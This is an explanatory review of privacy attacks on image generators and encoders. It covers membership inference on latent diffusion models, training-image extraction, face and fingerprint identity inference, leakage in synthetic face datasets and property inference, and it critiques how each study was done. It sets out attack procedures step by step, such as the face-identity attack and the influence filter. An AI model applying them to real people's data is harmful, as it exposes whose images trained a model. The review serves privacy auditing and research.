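Developers can train an encoder to leave an attribute out of its codes, which researchers call censoring. *Overlearning Reveals Sensitive Attributes* (2019) describes a way to undo it. The attacker uses their own data to learn how to convert censored codes into the codes an uncensored model gives the same records, then trains the attribute classifier on the converted codes.

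*TEMPER* (2026) uses a VAE to reduce the attributes that face-recognition embeddings reveal. One encoder produces a template, and another produces a separate code for the attribute. The decoder uses both to rebuild the original embedding, so the template doesn't have to contain the attribute. Divergence penalties limit the information in each code. This design encourages the encoder to leave the attribute out of the template but doesn't guarantee it, so a convincing test would include an attack like the one on censored codes.

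An attacker who has the matching decoder can turn each code back into an approximate copy of the record. Without that decoder, they can train a substitute on pairs of records and codes. If they can query the encoder, they can make as many pairs as they like. Otherwise they need some records whose codes they can identify in the table.

### Publishing codes and keeping the encoder private

Samuelson (2026), in *Informationally Compressive Anonymization*, proposes VEIL, a system that relies on this difficulty. Samuelson is an executive at Integrated Quantum Technologies. The data owner keeps the encoder on a trusted server and sends only codes to the outside systems that train and run a predictor. Unlike a VAE's encoder, this one adds no noise, and it is trained mainly to keep whatever helps the prediction, with reconstruction switched off by default. For MNIST, it reduces each image's 784 pixels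 to two numbers, from which a simple classifier identifies the digit with 98.6% accuracy.

Samuelson proves that such an encoder can't be inverted. A continuous function from many dimensions to fewer must give some different inputs the same output, so no attacker can always recover the exact input. The theorem applies to any continuous encoder that reduces the number of dimensions, including the means of a typical VAE. However, it guarantees little privacy. If two nearly identical photographs of one face share a code, the theorem is satisfied, but an attacker who recovers either photograph has recovered the face. The paper also estimates the chance of exact recovery at about 1 in $2^{32D}$ for a record with $D$ values, even if the attacker has the encoder. This estimate assumes that all possible inputs are equally likely and share the same code.

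Samuelson also tested the design by training an attacker's decoder on matching pairs of records and codes from eight datasets. The decoder never did significantly better than a baseline that always guessed the average record. On Fashion-MNIST and a set of mammograms it did far worse, scoring −45 and −97 where the baseline would score 0. A decoder that had learned to ignore the code could have matched the baseline, so the training evidently failed. The MNIST result is also suspicious, because the code reveals the digit almost every time, and a decoder that returned the average image of that digit would beat the baseline. The test therefore seems too weak to show that an attacker cannot recover approximate copies of records.

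Attribute inference did succeed on those two image sets. An attacker with labelled codes could tell whether a digit was odd with accuracy 35 percentage points above the baseline, and whether a garment was for the upper body with accuracy 40 points above it. Both attributes follow from the label that the encoder had learned to preserve. The attack had no significant success on the other six datasets. It succeeded on five of the eight when Samuelson used differential privacy instead, but as the paper notes, differential privacy doesn't aim to hide such correlations.

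Samuelson's membership tests checked whether a record had been used to train the outside predictor, not the encoder, and found no significant leakage on any dataset. They don't show whether a table of codes reveals which people's records the encoder was trained on. Keeping the encoder private blocks EncoderMI, which has to query the encoder with altered copies of a record, and stops attackers from making their own pairs of records and codes.

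It offers less protection if attackers can match some of the codes to known people. Timestamps, request numbers or even row order might be enough, so Samuelson recommends removing them and preventing bulk downloads.

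## The decoder in latent diffusion models

A latent diffusion model combines a VAE with a diffusion network that generates latent codes. Developers first train the VAE to compress images, then freeze its weights and encode every training image. They then mix random noise into the codes and train the diffusion network to predict that noise. To generate an image, the program starts with a random code, removes the noise step by step, and runs the result through the decoder. Working with codes instead of pixels saves a lot of computation because the codes are much smaller. The autoencoder of Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, turns a colour photograph of 256 by 256 pixels (196,608 numbers) into a code of 4,096 numbers.

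The VAE and the diffusion network both learn from real images, but not always the same ones. An attack on the whole model could be detecting memorisation in either network or both. Most published attacks target the diffusion network, and recent work uses the decoder to make them stronger.

### Attacks on the predicted noise

At step $t$ of the noising process, the diffusion network receives

$$z_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\, z + \sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}\, \varepsilon$$

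where $z$ is the code of a real image, $\varepsilon$ is Gaussian noise, and $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 at the first step to nearly 0 at the last. The network returns an estimate $\hat\varepsilon(z_t, t)$ of the noise. Four attacks use this estimate, and in each of them a small result suggests a member:

- The loss attack adds random noise to the candidate's code and measures the error in the network's prediction.
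- PIA runs the network on the clean code, uses the prediction as the noise, and measures how far the next prediction differs from it.
- SecMI, the attack that Duan and colleagues ran on CIFAR-10, moves a noisy code one step forward and back and measures how far it ends up from where it started.
- SimA gives the network the clean code, labelled as if it came from step $t$, and measures the size of the prediction.

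Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Score-based Membership Inference on Diffusion Models*, introduced SimA and explained why it works. A network that fitted its training codes perfectly would predict

$$\hat\varepsilon(z, t) = \frac{z - \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\mu_t(z)}{\sqrt{1 - \bar\alpha_t}}$$

where $\mu_t(z)$ is an average of the training codes that gives nearly all the weight to those closest to $z$. Suppose the codes have one entry, the training codes are 1 and 2, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.99. For the member at 1, the average is 1 and the prediction is 0.05. For a non-member at 1.3, the average is still 1, but the prediction is 3.05.

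The attack would wrongly flag a non-member almost exactly halfway between the two training codes, because its prediction would also be near zero. Rao and colleagues argue that real images rarely fall on such midpoints when codes have many entries.

### Compression and leakage

SimA reached an AUC of 0.90 against a public diffusion model that works directly on the pixels of ImageNet photographs. It reached only 0.56 against a public latent diffusion model trained on the same collection, and none of the five attacks that Rao and colleagues tried exceeded 0.57 on the latent model. They used the same 3,000 members and 3,000 non-members for both models.

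The two models differ in more than the VAE, so this comparison can't show that compression caused the drop. Rao and colleagues therefore ran a controlled experiment, training a series of VAEs on 25,000 CIFAR-10 images. They multiplied the divergence term in the objective by a weight $\beta$ between 0 and 1, where a higher $\beta$ limits how much detail the codes can hold. They then froze each VAE and trained a diffusion network on its codes for 2,048 epochs, deliberately long enough to make it leak training data.

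A small $\beta$ raised the attack's AUC compared with no penalty, and the paper doesn't explain why. As $\beta$ increased further, the AUC fell steadily, while image quality hardly changed until $\beta$ was much larger. Training the VAE with a discriminator that tells reconstructed images from originals also lowered the AUC and improved the images.

Their check on quality was weak. They computed FID from only 1,000 generated images and compared these with the training images, so a model that copied its training data would also have scored well. They also attacked only the diffusion network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a higher $\beta$ or the extra discriminator changed what the VAE itself leaked. A developer who published that discriminator would be releasing another network trained on the real images.

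### How a decoder stretches its codes

Rao, Qu and Moyer (2025), in *Latent Diffusion Inversion Requires Understanding the Latent Space*, studied which images, and which entries of their codes, leak most from a latent diffusion model. They found that this depends on how strongly the decoder reacts to small changes in a code.

The decoder's Jacobian, $J$, is a table of these reactions. It has a row for each pixel value and a column for each entry of the code, and each cell contains the rate at which that pixel value changes with that entry. Multiplying the Jacobian by its own transpose gives the pullback metric:

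$$G(z) = J(z)^\top J(z)$$

If a code moves by a tiny step $dz$, the decoded image moves by a distance whose square is $dz^\top G\, dz$, where $G$ is the pullback metric. The metric therefore measures the distance between codes by how different their decoded images are.

A toy decoder with two latent entries and three pixels shows how this works:

$$D(z_1, z_2) = (z_1^2,\; z_1 + z_2,\; z_2)$$

$$J = \begin{pmatrix} 2z_1 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad G = \begin{pmatrix} 4z_1^2 + 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

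The local distortion is $\sqrt{\det G}$, the factor by which the decoder enlarges a tiny patch of codes around $z$.

| Code | Decoded image | $G_{11}$ | $G_{22}$ | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | (0, 1, 1) | 1 | 2 | $\sqrt{1 \times 2 - 1} = 1$ |
| (1, 1) | (1, 2, 1) | 5 | 2 | $\sqrt{5 \times 2 - 1} = 3$ |

At the code (1, 1), increasing $z_1$ by 0.01 moves the image by about $0.01 \times \sqrt{5} \approx 0.022$, and increasing $z_2$ by the same amount moves it by about 0.014. A tiny square of codes around (1, 1) becomes a patch of images with three times the area. A tiny square around (0, 1) keeps its area, and changing $z_2$ there moves the image more than changing $z_1$ by the same amount.

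The Jacobian of Stable Diffusion's decoder has more than 800 million entries for a 256-by-256 image, so Rao and colleagues avoid writing it out. They use standard software to multiply the Jacobian or its transpose by chosen vectors. From a few such products, they estimate the 20 largest stretching factors and add up their logarithms. The sum covers only 20 of as many as 4,096 directions, so it is a proxy for the full distortion.

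### More distortion, more leakage

To test whether distortion matters, Rao and colleagues pooled the members and non-members of each dataset, divided them into four groups by distortion, and ran SimA within each group. Comparing images with similar distortion prevents the attack from succeeding just because members and non-members differ in distortion.

The AUC was higher in the groups with more distortion. The differences were large on CIFAR-10, where distortion varies a lot between images, and small on CelebA, where it is nearly uniform. On ImageNet, the curves for the four groups cross at about step 70 of the noising process, and only after that do the groups with more distortion have the higher AUC. Rao and colleagues discount the earliest steps, where SimA is unreliable.

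Distortion partly reflects how much fine detail an image has. Its correlation with high-frequency content (edges and textures) was 0.72 on CIFAR-10 and 0.64 on ImageNet, but −0.29 on CelebA, where the faces are all aligned. Some of the extra leakage on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet could therefore come from detailed images being easier to memorise, regardless of the decoder.

However, directly filtering out fine detail made the PIA attack less effective, cutting its AUC from 0.93 to 0.73 against Stable Diffusion models trained on MS-COCO photographs. A similar filter had helped attacks on pixel-based models.

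### Dropping the entries that matter least

Rao and colleagues also scored each entry of a code by its influence, the squared rate at which the whole image changes with that entry. The influence of entry $i$ is the diagonal cell $G_{ii}$. In the toy example, the influences at (1, 1) are 5 and 2.

They estimate all the influences together by drawing a random Gaussian vector $v$ with one number per pixel value, computing $J^\top v$, and squaring each entry of the result:

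$$G_{ii} = \mathbb{E}_v\big[(J^\top v)_i^2\big]$$

At (1, 1), $J^\top v$ is $(2v_1 + v_2,\; v_2 + v_3)$. The entries of $v$ are independent with variance 1, so the squares of these two components average $4 + 1 = 5$ and $1 + 1 = 2$, which are the squared lengths of the columns of $J$. Each draw of $v$ takes one backward pass through the decoder, however many entries the code has.

Rao and colleagues found that eight draws per image were enough. An average of eight squared Gaussians has a standard error of half its true value, so individual scores are rough, but the attack needs only an approximate ranking.

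The filter then drops the 40% of entries with the least influence and computes the attack's score from the rest. The next table uses invented numbers and assumes, for simplicity, that the influences are the same for both images.

| Entry | Influence | Predicted noise, member | Predicted noise, non-member |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 7 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
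| 5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Length, all entries | | 1.30 | 1.28 |
| Length, entries 1–3 | | 0.24 | 0.71 |

With all five entries, the member has the slightly larger prediction, so SimA ranks the pair wrongly. Without the last two entries, the member's prediction is clearly smaller.

Rao and colleagues suggest that influential entries give the diffusion network a stronger training signal through the reconstruction. But they also note that the decoder plays no part in training the diffusion network. The VAE's objective may be a better explanation. It does not reward the encoder for storing information in an entry that barely affects the image, so that entry stays close to random noise and the diffusion network has little there to memorise.

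### Results on six datasets

The experiments covered six datasets, each with separate members and non-members. For CIFAR-10 (25,000 members) and CelebA (30,000), Rao and colleagues trained both the VAE and the diffusion network on the members. For ImageNet, they trained only the diffusion network and used a public autoencoder from Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. They report 50,000 ImageNet training images in one place and 100,000 in another.

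For the other three datasets, they fine-tuned the diffusion network of Stable Diffusion, continuing its training on new images. The members were 2,500 photographs from MS-COCO, 10,000 from Flickr and about 400 pictures of Pokémon characters.

They ran all four attacks with and without the filter. As a control, they also ran SimA after dropping a random 40% of the entries. The first four columns of results are for SimA, and the last is the average gain over all four attacks.

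| Dataset | AUC, all entries | AUC, random drop | AUC, filtered | TPR at 1% FPR, before and after filtering | Average AUC gain, four attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.891 | 0.864 | 0.913 | 20%, 25% | 0.025 |
| CelebA | 0.847 | 0.831 | 0.882 | 11%, 17% | 0.032 |
| ImageNet | 0.696 | 0.693 | 0.726 | 4%, 8% | 0.032 |
| Pokémon | 0.935 | 0.934 | 0.948 | 20%, 52% | 0.011 |
| MS-COCO | 0.937 | 0.936 | 0.969 | 30%, 49% | 0.029 |
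| Flickr | 0.700 | 0.699 | 0.736 | 3%, 3% | 0.026 |

The filter improved every attack on every dataset, while dropping random entries always made SimA slightly worse. The gain therefore comes from choosing the right entries rather than from shortening the codes.

The rise from 20% to 52% on Pokémon is the most striking result but also one of the least certain. SimA identified 217 members instead of 85, but with about 400 non-members, the 1% limit allows only four false positives, so different scores for a few non-members could change the figure a lot. The MS-COCO result is more reliable because it uses 2,500 non-members.

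All the figures may somewhat overstate how well the attacks work, because Rao and colleagues report the best result over the first 300 steps of the noising process, and a real attacker wouldn't know which step works best. This bias is present with and without the filter, so it matters less for comparing the two.

In a test on ImageNet with different cut-offs, the entries leaked unevenly. SimA's AUC was 0.697 with all entries and peaked at 0.726 when the filter dropped 40% of them. It was 0.660 with only the most influential 10% and 0.547, little better than guessing, with only the least influential 10%. The true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate was highest, at 9%, when the filter dropped 70%.

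The filter also worked with VQ-GAN, an autoencoder that rounds each part of the code to the nearest entry in a learned list. The filter raised SimA's AUC by 0.027 to 0.039 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

### The scale of the codes

The VAE also affects which noise level reveals the most about the training data. *Where Flow Matching Leaks* (Sesmat, Meseguer-Brocal and Peeters, 2026) studies flow matching, a relative of diffusion that newer image and audio generators use. Training mixes a noise sample $X_0$ and a latent code $X_1$ into $(1-\lambda)X_0 + \lambda X_1$, and the network learns to predict $X_1 - X_0$.

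The gap between the errors on training data and on new data was small at both ends, where the input is pure noise or a clean code, and largest in between. If the entries of the noise and of the code are independent Gaussians with variances $\sigma_0^2$ and $\sigma_1^2$, the gap peaks at

$$\lambda^* = \frac{\sigma_0^2}{\sigma_0^2 + \sigma_1^2}$$

At that point, the difference can't be predicted linearly from the mixture. The network has to use subtler patterns, and training doesn't separate those that hold for all data from the peculiarities of single records. With noise of variance 1, the gap peaks at 0.5 for codes of variance 1 and at 0.2 for codes of variance 4, so an auditor could use the variance of the codes to decide where to test. The formula located the peak well when its assumptions held, and the gap had the same shape in all the audio and image experiments.

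The gap grew during training while the usual validation measures looked stable. Sesmat and colleagues point out that those measures average over all values of $\lambda$, which dilutes a gap concentrated around one value.

### Whose data leaks

In the Stable Diffusion experiments, Rao and colleagues chose datasets from outside the model's original training data and left the autoencoder unchanged. The VAE therefore never trained on the members, and its decoder can't have memorised the Pokémon pictures. The decoder's Jacobian only shows where the diffusion network leaks. The same is probably true of ImageNet, where the autoencoder also came from elsewhere.

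For CIFAR-10 and CelebA, the source of the leak is less clear, because the VAE trained on the members too. An overfitted encoder could give members systematically different codes from non-members, and SimA might detect that difference even if the diffusion network had memorised nothing. The filter helped about as much on these two datasets as on the others, so its benefit doesn't depend on the VAE having trained on the members. But this doesn't show how much of the AUC of 0.89 on CIFAR-10 comes from each network.

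Separating the two would require dividing the data into four groups.

| Group | In the VAE's training set | In the diffusion network's training set |
|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No |
| C | No | Yes |
| D | No | No |

The CIFAR-10 and CelebA experiments compare A with D, and the Stable Diffusion experiments compare C with D. Comparing B with D would show what the VAE leaks by itself, and the reconstruction attack on the encoder and decoder could be run on the same two groups. Using distortion alone as the attack score on the existing models would take less compute. If it separated members from non-members on CIFAR-10, the VAE would be leaking. Rao and colleagues report neither test.

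The distinction matters because many models can share one autoencoder. If a hospital fine-tunes Stable Diffusion on its scans, keeps the public autoencoder and publishes the result, the diffusion network exposes the hospital's patients, but the autoencoder's own training images are no more exposed than before. If the hospital instead trains its own autoencoder and publishes it as a general tool for medical images, its patients' data may leak from every model that others build with it. Training the diffusion network with differential privacy would not protect these patients, because it limits only what that network learns.

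The decoder gives the attacker a modest advantage in the first case. Without it, an attacker who could encode the candidate images could still reach an AUC of 0.94 with SimA on the MS-COCO model. Hiding the decoder would not help if it is already public.

How long the diffusion network trains seems to matter more. Rao and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on the same number of MS-COCO photographs in both papers. SimA's AUC was about 0.67 after 50,000 steps in the earlier paper and 0.94 after 100,000 steps in the later one. Other settings may also have changed, since the AUC on Flickr rose from about 0.63 to 0.70 with the same number of steps.

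### Images from the original training set

Fine-tuned models probably leak much more than the original Stable Diffusion, which was trained on a very large number of images. When Rao and colleagues attacked the original model directly, with photographs from MS-COCO as non-members, no attack had an AUC above 0.56.

They repeated the test with non-members from a collection closer to the training data. PIA then reached an AUC of 0.64, but the loss attack fell to 0.37, much worse than guessing. An AUC that low suggests that the two groups of images differed in some way besides membership. Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models* that non-members from unrelated collections can make attacks look better than they are, and used a benchmark that matches members and non-members.

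They also give a reason why the VAE protects the original training images. Many attacks alter the candidate image slightly and check how the model's output changes. The encoder smooths these alterations away before they reach the diffusion network, and the noise hides most of what remains, so members and non-members give similar results. Qi and colleagues instead change the caption, which doesn't pass through the VAE. They reword it several times, generate images from each version, and measure how closely the best ones match the candidate. For a member, the outputs should stay close to the original even when the wording changes.

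This attack needs only the finished images, and it did better than earlier attacks that had access to the model's internal values. The autoencoder therefore protects the model against only one kind of attack.

### Does the autoencoder leak its own training images?

No one seems to have published a membership attack on the autoencoder of a large latent diffusion model. The closest tests in 2026 come from medical imaging and look at generated images. Researchers in that field call the autoencoder a tokenizer.

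*What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?* (2026) tested whether the compressed code leaks training data. For each combination of tokenizer and dataset, the researchers found the most similar training image for each of up to 10,000 generated images. They did the same for real test images and set a similarity threshold that 5% of them exceeded. If the model didn't copy, about 5% of the generated images should exceed it too. They measured similarity with two networks, one built to detect copies and one that compares content, and flagged a combination only if both agreed. Copying was mild, and it weakened as the tokenizer compressed the images more.

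That fits the finding that a tighter VAE makes the diffusion network leak less. However, both networks contribute to every generated image, so the test can't show which one did the copying. The test could also miss a tokenizer that had memorised its training scans if the generator never produced the codes that would reveal them.

*Tokenizer-Generator Coupling in Medical Image Generation* (2026) divided the median distance from a generated chest X-ray to its nearest training image by the median distance between neighbouring training images. A ratio below 1 would mean the generated images were closer to the training images than the training images were to each other. For latent diffusion models built on a VAE or an ordinary autoencoder, the ratio was about 1.07 to 1.12, among the lowest in the study but not low enough to suggest exact copying. New real X-rays would also give a ratio near 1,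 so a ratio in this range may only mean that the generated images are realistic.

The models were trained on 78,000 images, and the researchers say that their check is not a formal privacy audit and should be repeated on smaller or more sensitive datasets. A median would also miss copying that affected only a few patients. Hilprecht and colleagues' reconstruction attack would be a more direct test, with the tokenizer's training scans as members and a matched set of new scans as non-members. Anyone with a published medical tokenizer and a list of its training images could run it.

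## Copies, identities and dataset properties in generated output

A membership attack tests whether a record the attacker already has was in the training set. Generated output can reveal more. It may contain a near-copy of a training image the attacker has never had, or the face of someone whose photographs trained the model, in a pose none of those photographs shows. It also reveals the rough makeup of the training set, such as the share of men, even when the generator hasn't overfitted.

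### Copies of training images

Carlini, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, searched the output of GANs and diffusion models for copies of CIFAR-10 photographs. A fixed limit on pixel distance turned out to be a poor test. Even at a very strict limit, nearly all the "copies" were plain blue skies and green landscapes, which lie close to many training images without copying any of them. The researchers therefore asked whether a generated image $\hat{x}$ was unusually close to its nearest training image $x$:

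$$\frac{\|\hat{x} - x\|}{\alpha \cdot \text{average of } \|\hat{x} - y\|}$$

The average is over the 50 training images $y$ closest to $\hat{x}$, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. A result below 1 means the nearest image is less than half as far from $\hat{x}$ as those 50 are on average. One generated sky was 0.06 from its nearest training image, but it didn't count because many other skies were about as close. Another image was 0.07 from its nearest neighbour, while almost every other training image was more than 0.2 away, so its ratio was roughly 0.7 and it counted.

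They then generated about a million images from each of seven published models, all trained on the full 50,000 images, and counted the distinct training images that appeared in the output.

| Model | Type | Training images copied | FID (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN-ADA | GAN | 150 | 2.9 |
| DiffBigGAN | GAN | 57 | 4.6 |
| E2GAN | GAN | 95 | 11.3 |
| NDA | GAN | 70 | 12.6 |
| WGAN-ALP | GAN | 49 | 13.0 |
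| OpenAI-DDPM | Diffusion | 301 | 2.9 |
| DDPM | Diffusion | 232 | 3.2 |

The diffusion model copied twice as many training images as the best GAN at the same image quality. Carlini, Hayes and colleagues also conclude that better generators memorise more. Among the GANs, the evidence for this comes mostly from StyleGAN-ADA, since DiffBigGAN produced the second-best images but copied fewer training images than two much worse models.

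Even 150 images are only 0.3% of the training set, but membership leaked far more widely. The researchers attacked the discriminators of GANs they had trained themselves, using other GANs for comparison, and identified up to nearly 30% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The search for copies also required the training set, so an outsider with a million generated images would have the copies but would need some other test to identify them.

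GANs and diffusion models copied many of the same training images, even though a GAN's generator never receives a training image and a diffusion model trains by reconstructing them. A StyleGAN trained on half of CIFAR-10 copied 361 images, and diffusion models trained for the same study copied 1,280. The two sets shared 244 images, when about 10 would be expected by chance. Some images therefore seem to be easy to memorise however a model is trained.

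Feng, Guo and colleagues (2021), in *When do GANs replicate?*, measured how copying depends on the size of the training set. They trained BigGAN and StyleGAN2 on between 200 and 30,000 photographs of faces, flowers or bedrooms. They then generated 1,024 images from each GAN and counted those within a fixed pixel distance of a training image. The count misses copies shifted a few pixels sideways, but they accepted this because a strict definition gives stronger evidence that copying happens.

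With the smallest sets, the GANs produced almost exact copies, and copying faded as the sets grew. The share of copies $P$ fitted the formula

$$P = a^{\,b\mu - c}$$

where $\mu$ is the intrinsic dimension of the training set, an estimate of how many independent ways its images vary. The values of $a$ (0.96 to 0.98) and $c$ (about 100) were nearly the same for every combination of GAN and dataset, and only $b$ differed much.

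Feng and colleagues say copying also falls exponentially with the number of images $n$, but their formulas imply a slower decline. They found that $n$ grows exponentially with $\mu$, and substituting one formula into the other gives $P \propto n^{-k}$ for some constant $k$. Under this power law, the share of copies falls by a constant factor with each doubling of the dataset, rather than with each fixed number of added images. If each doubling halved the share, a GAN that copied in 20% of its output at 1,000 images would still copy in 0.6% at 32,000. A test on 1,024 samples can easily miss copying at the rates found on CIFAR-10, so finding no copies doesn't mean a model never copies.

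Since only $b$ has to be estimated, a developer could train one GAN on a small early part of a dataset and predict how much more data would stop the copying. The predicted size was typically off by about 1,600 images. For BigGAN, it was off by 22,000 on faces and almost 15 million on bedrooms, so it is only a rough guide.

Human raters also scored the quality of the generated images. In three of the six combinations, their ratings were high when the GAN was copying, fell as the dataset grew, and rose again once there was enough data to learn from. A hospital that trains a GAN on a few hundred scans and gets surprisingly realistic results should therefore check whether the images are copies of its patients' scans.

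### Recognising a person

Copy counts say nothing about a generator that shows a real person's face from a new angle. Webster, Rabin and colleagues (2021), in *This Person (Probably) Exists*, tested for this directly. Their attacker has a list of people and some photographs of each, none of which the GAN trained on, and wants to know which of them were in the training data. The attack works as follows:

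1. Train a face classifier to recognise everyone on the list.
2. Generate twice as many faces as there are names on the list.
3. Let the classifier assign each generated face to the person it most resembles.
4. Accuse everyone whose count passes a threshold.

Their main experiments used VGGFace2, a collection with many photographs of each person, and a list of 8,631 people. The table shows results for StyleGAN with a threshold of 20 generated faces, ten times the number each person would get if the classifier assigned the faces evenly.

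| People in training set | Photographs | Correct accusations, guessing | Correct accusations, attack | Training people caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10,000 | 0.3% | 25% | 57% |
| 111 | 40,000 | 1.3% | 70% | 37% |
| 220 | 80,000 | 2.5% | 76% | 17% |
| 440 | 160,000 | 5% | 43% | 3% |
| 880 | 320,000 | 10% | 14% | 0.3% |

The training set held 40,000 photographs of 111 people. Using only generated images, the attacker identified about 59 people as members and was right about 41 of them, with a false-positive rate of about 0.2%. The set was twice the size at which GAN-Leaks found only weak leakage of face records from samples, but for this attack the number of people matters more than the number of photographs. GAN-Leaks had already reported higher AUCs when all of a person's photographs were in the training set.

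Adding more people to the training set didn't protect those with many photographs. Webster and colleagues trained a StyleGAN on 2,000 people with 20 photographs each and 80 people with 300 each. The attack identified 22.5% of the 80 as being in the training set, and 56% of its identifications were correct, compared with 1% for guessing. It could not distinguish the other 2,000 people from people outside the training set. A celebrity in a web-scraped dataset, or a patient with years of follow-up scans, is similarly overrepresented.

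Longer training also made the attack more precise, even after StyleGAN's images stopped improving at about 17,000 iterations. Stopping there would have limited the attack's precision without reducing image quality.

The classifier assigns every face to someone on the list, even if the face resembles nobody on it. If no one on the list was in the training set, anyone the attack identified as a training member would be a false positive. A person with a very common type of face may also match many faces from any generator. The attack doesn't correct for this, though comparing the match counts with those from a GAN trained on other people might.

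### Fingerprints from another scan

Fingerprints make the difference between a record and a person especially clear, because scans of the same finger differ. In *Fingerprint Membership and Identity Inference Against Generative Adversarial Networks*, Cavasin, Mari and colleagues (2024) used a dataset of 500 people, with eight fingers per person and five scans per finger. They trained four GANs on three scans per finger from 50 to 400 people and kept the other two scans for the attack.

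The attack uses LOGAN's surrogate, which the researchers call a shadow GAN. The attacker decides when to stop training the shadow GAN by comparing the Inception Score of its output with that of the victim's output.

Cavasin and colleagues ran the attack twice against each victim GAN. In the record test, the positive scans were ones the GAN had trained on. In the identity test, they were the two unused scans of the same fingers. In both tests, half of the pool was negative scans from people outside the training set, so guessing would be right half the time.

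| People in training set | Top 20, same scans | Top 20, other scans | Top half, same scans | Top half, other scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 14 | 12 | 59% | 58% |
| 200 | 19 | 18 | 57% | 57% |
| 100 | 12 | 13 | 54% | 54% |
| 50 | 13 | 12 | 66% | 68% |

The researchers describe near-perfect recognition of many fingerprints, which is fair only for the top 20 in the second row. Random guessing would get 12 or more out of 20 right about a quarter of the time. The top-half results are better evidence than the top-20 results because they cover between 800 and 2,000 scans. For the largest training set, the attack placed 1,172 positives in the top half, where guessing would place 1,000, and that gap is far too large to be chance. The leak is therefore real but small for most fingers.

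The attack works almost as well when the attacker has a different scan of the same finger. The record test used other people's fingers as negatives, so a discriminator that recognised only the finger, and not the particular scan, would do equally well on both tests. Testing whether the exact scan leaks would require comparing the training scans with unused scans of the same fingers. The near-equal results suggest that the difference would be small. Two of the counts for the top half, 1,133 and 869, are identical in both tests, which is either a coincidence or an error in the published table.

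An attacker who can use any scan no longer needs access to the training set. A print from an old leak or a badly protected door lock would be enough, and the company that trained the GAN has no control over those sources.

Abbas, Purnapatra and colleagues (2025), in *Conditional Synthetic Live and Spoof Fingerprint Generation*, trained StyleGAN2-ADA and StyleGAN3 on 20,844 fingerprints from 338 people. They compared the generated prints with the real ones using matching software and found no significant evidence of leaked identities. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because matching software looks for a generated print that would pass as a real person's, while the shadow discriminator can detect a slight bias towards the training fingers that no single print shows. Each synthetic dataset also contained only 1,500 live prints, including repeated impressions of the same finger,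 which is too few to rule out rare copies.

### False matches in synthetic face datasets

Developers of face recognition now often train on synthetic faces to avoid using photographs scraped from the web without consent. In *Unveiling Synthetic Faces*, Otroshi Shahreza and Marcel (2024) checked six such datasets, two of them made with identity-conditioned StyleGANs. They used a face-recognition network to compare every synthetic face with every photograph in the generator's training data, then inspected the 1,500 most similar pairs for each dataset. In all six, they found pairs that several observers agreed showed the same person. Some leaks remained even in a dataset whose developer had removed synthetic faces that were too close to the training data.

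Looking at the pairs was necessary because the similarity scores alone prove little. At a threshold that wrongly matches one pair in 10,000, the network would match nearly every synthetic face to a training photograph as the same person. But comparing one synthetic face with the 494,000 photographs of CASIA-WebFace, on which several of these generators trained, should produce about 49 false matches by chance at that threshold. Some of the top pairs were also of children, whom face-recognition networks easily confuse, and some synthetic images contained no face.

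Borsukiewicz, Boutros and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Similarity Is Leakage*, showed how badly this can mislead. They compared nine synthetic face datasets with four real ones, including real ones not used to make the synthetic faces. The usual method flagged practically every synthetic face as leaked from CASIA-WebFace, even when the generator had never trained on it.

Their alternative uses the similarity between real people as a baseline for the synthetic faces. It finds the most similar real person to each synthetic identity, and the most similar other real person to each real one. The score is 100 times the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic identity has a closer match than a randomly chosen real one. A score of 50 means that synthetic people resemble real people no more than real people resemble each other.

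| Synthetic dataset | Real dataset | Trained on it | Score for identities | Score for single images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFace2 (GAN) | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 68.5 | 29.7 |
| IDNet (GAN) | CASIA-WebFace | Yes | 57.1 | 26.1 |
| SFace2 (GAN) | WebFace4M | No | 42.4 | 26.9 |
| IDNet (GAN) | WebFace4M | No | 44.9 | 29.2 |

The leak in both GAN datasets appears only after averaging all the images of each synthetic person, which cancels pose and lighting and leaves the face. Single images score well below 50, so they look safe. CASIA-WebFace has more than 10,000 people, many more than the 880 at which Webster and colleagues' attack weakened. The GANs behind SFace2 and IDNet received each person's identity as a label during training, which probably made it easier to store a face for each label.

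CemiFace, a dataset made with a diffusion model, had the worst score, 93. Five of the 55 images of each CemiFace person were copies of a real photograph, but the score was still 89 without them. The real faces came from the data that steered the generator towards particular identities, not from its training data, so an audit of the training set alone would have missed them. Because the score is an average over a whole dataset, a score below 50 can't rule out a few leaked people.

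### The make-up of the training set

Sensitive information can describe a whole dataset rather than any single record. A company may not want competitors to know the age profile of its customers, or a clinic the share of its patients who tested positive. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Property Inference Attacks Against GANs*, showed that an attacker can estimate such shares from the generator's output. The attacker draws samples, runs a classifier on each (for example, one that recognises men and women), and uses the share of samples in each class as the estimate.

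They trained 40 GANs for each of five tasks, with the true share set to 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% or 70%. The table gives the average error in percentage points for three of the tasks. The second column of results is for an attacker who can choose the latent codes.

| Training data | Share to estimate | 20,000 random samples | 100 chosen codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA, 40,000 faces | Men | 2.4 | 9.8 |
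| Asian faces, 10,800 | People aged 18 to 20 | 9.7 | 10.1 |
| US census, 4,200 records | High earners | 2.9 | 4.5 |

Zhou and colleagues don't give a baseline for these errors. An attacker who always answered 50% would be off by 12 points on average. Compared with that, the estimates for men and high earners from random samples are very good, and the age estimates are barely useful.

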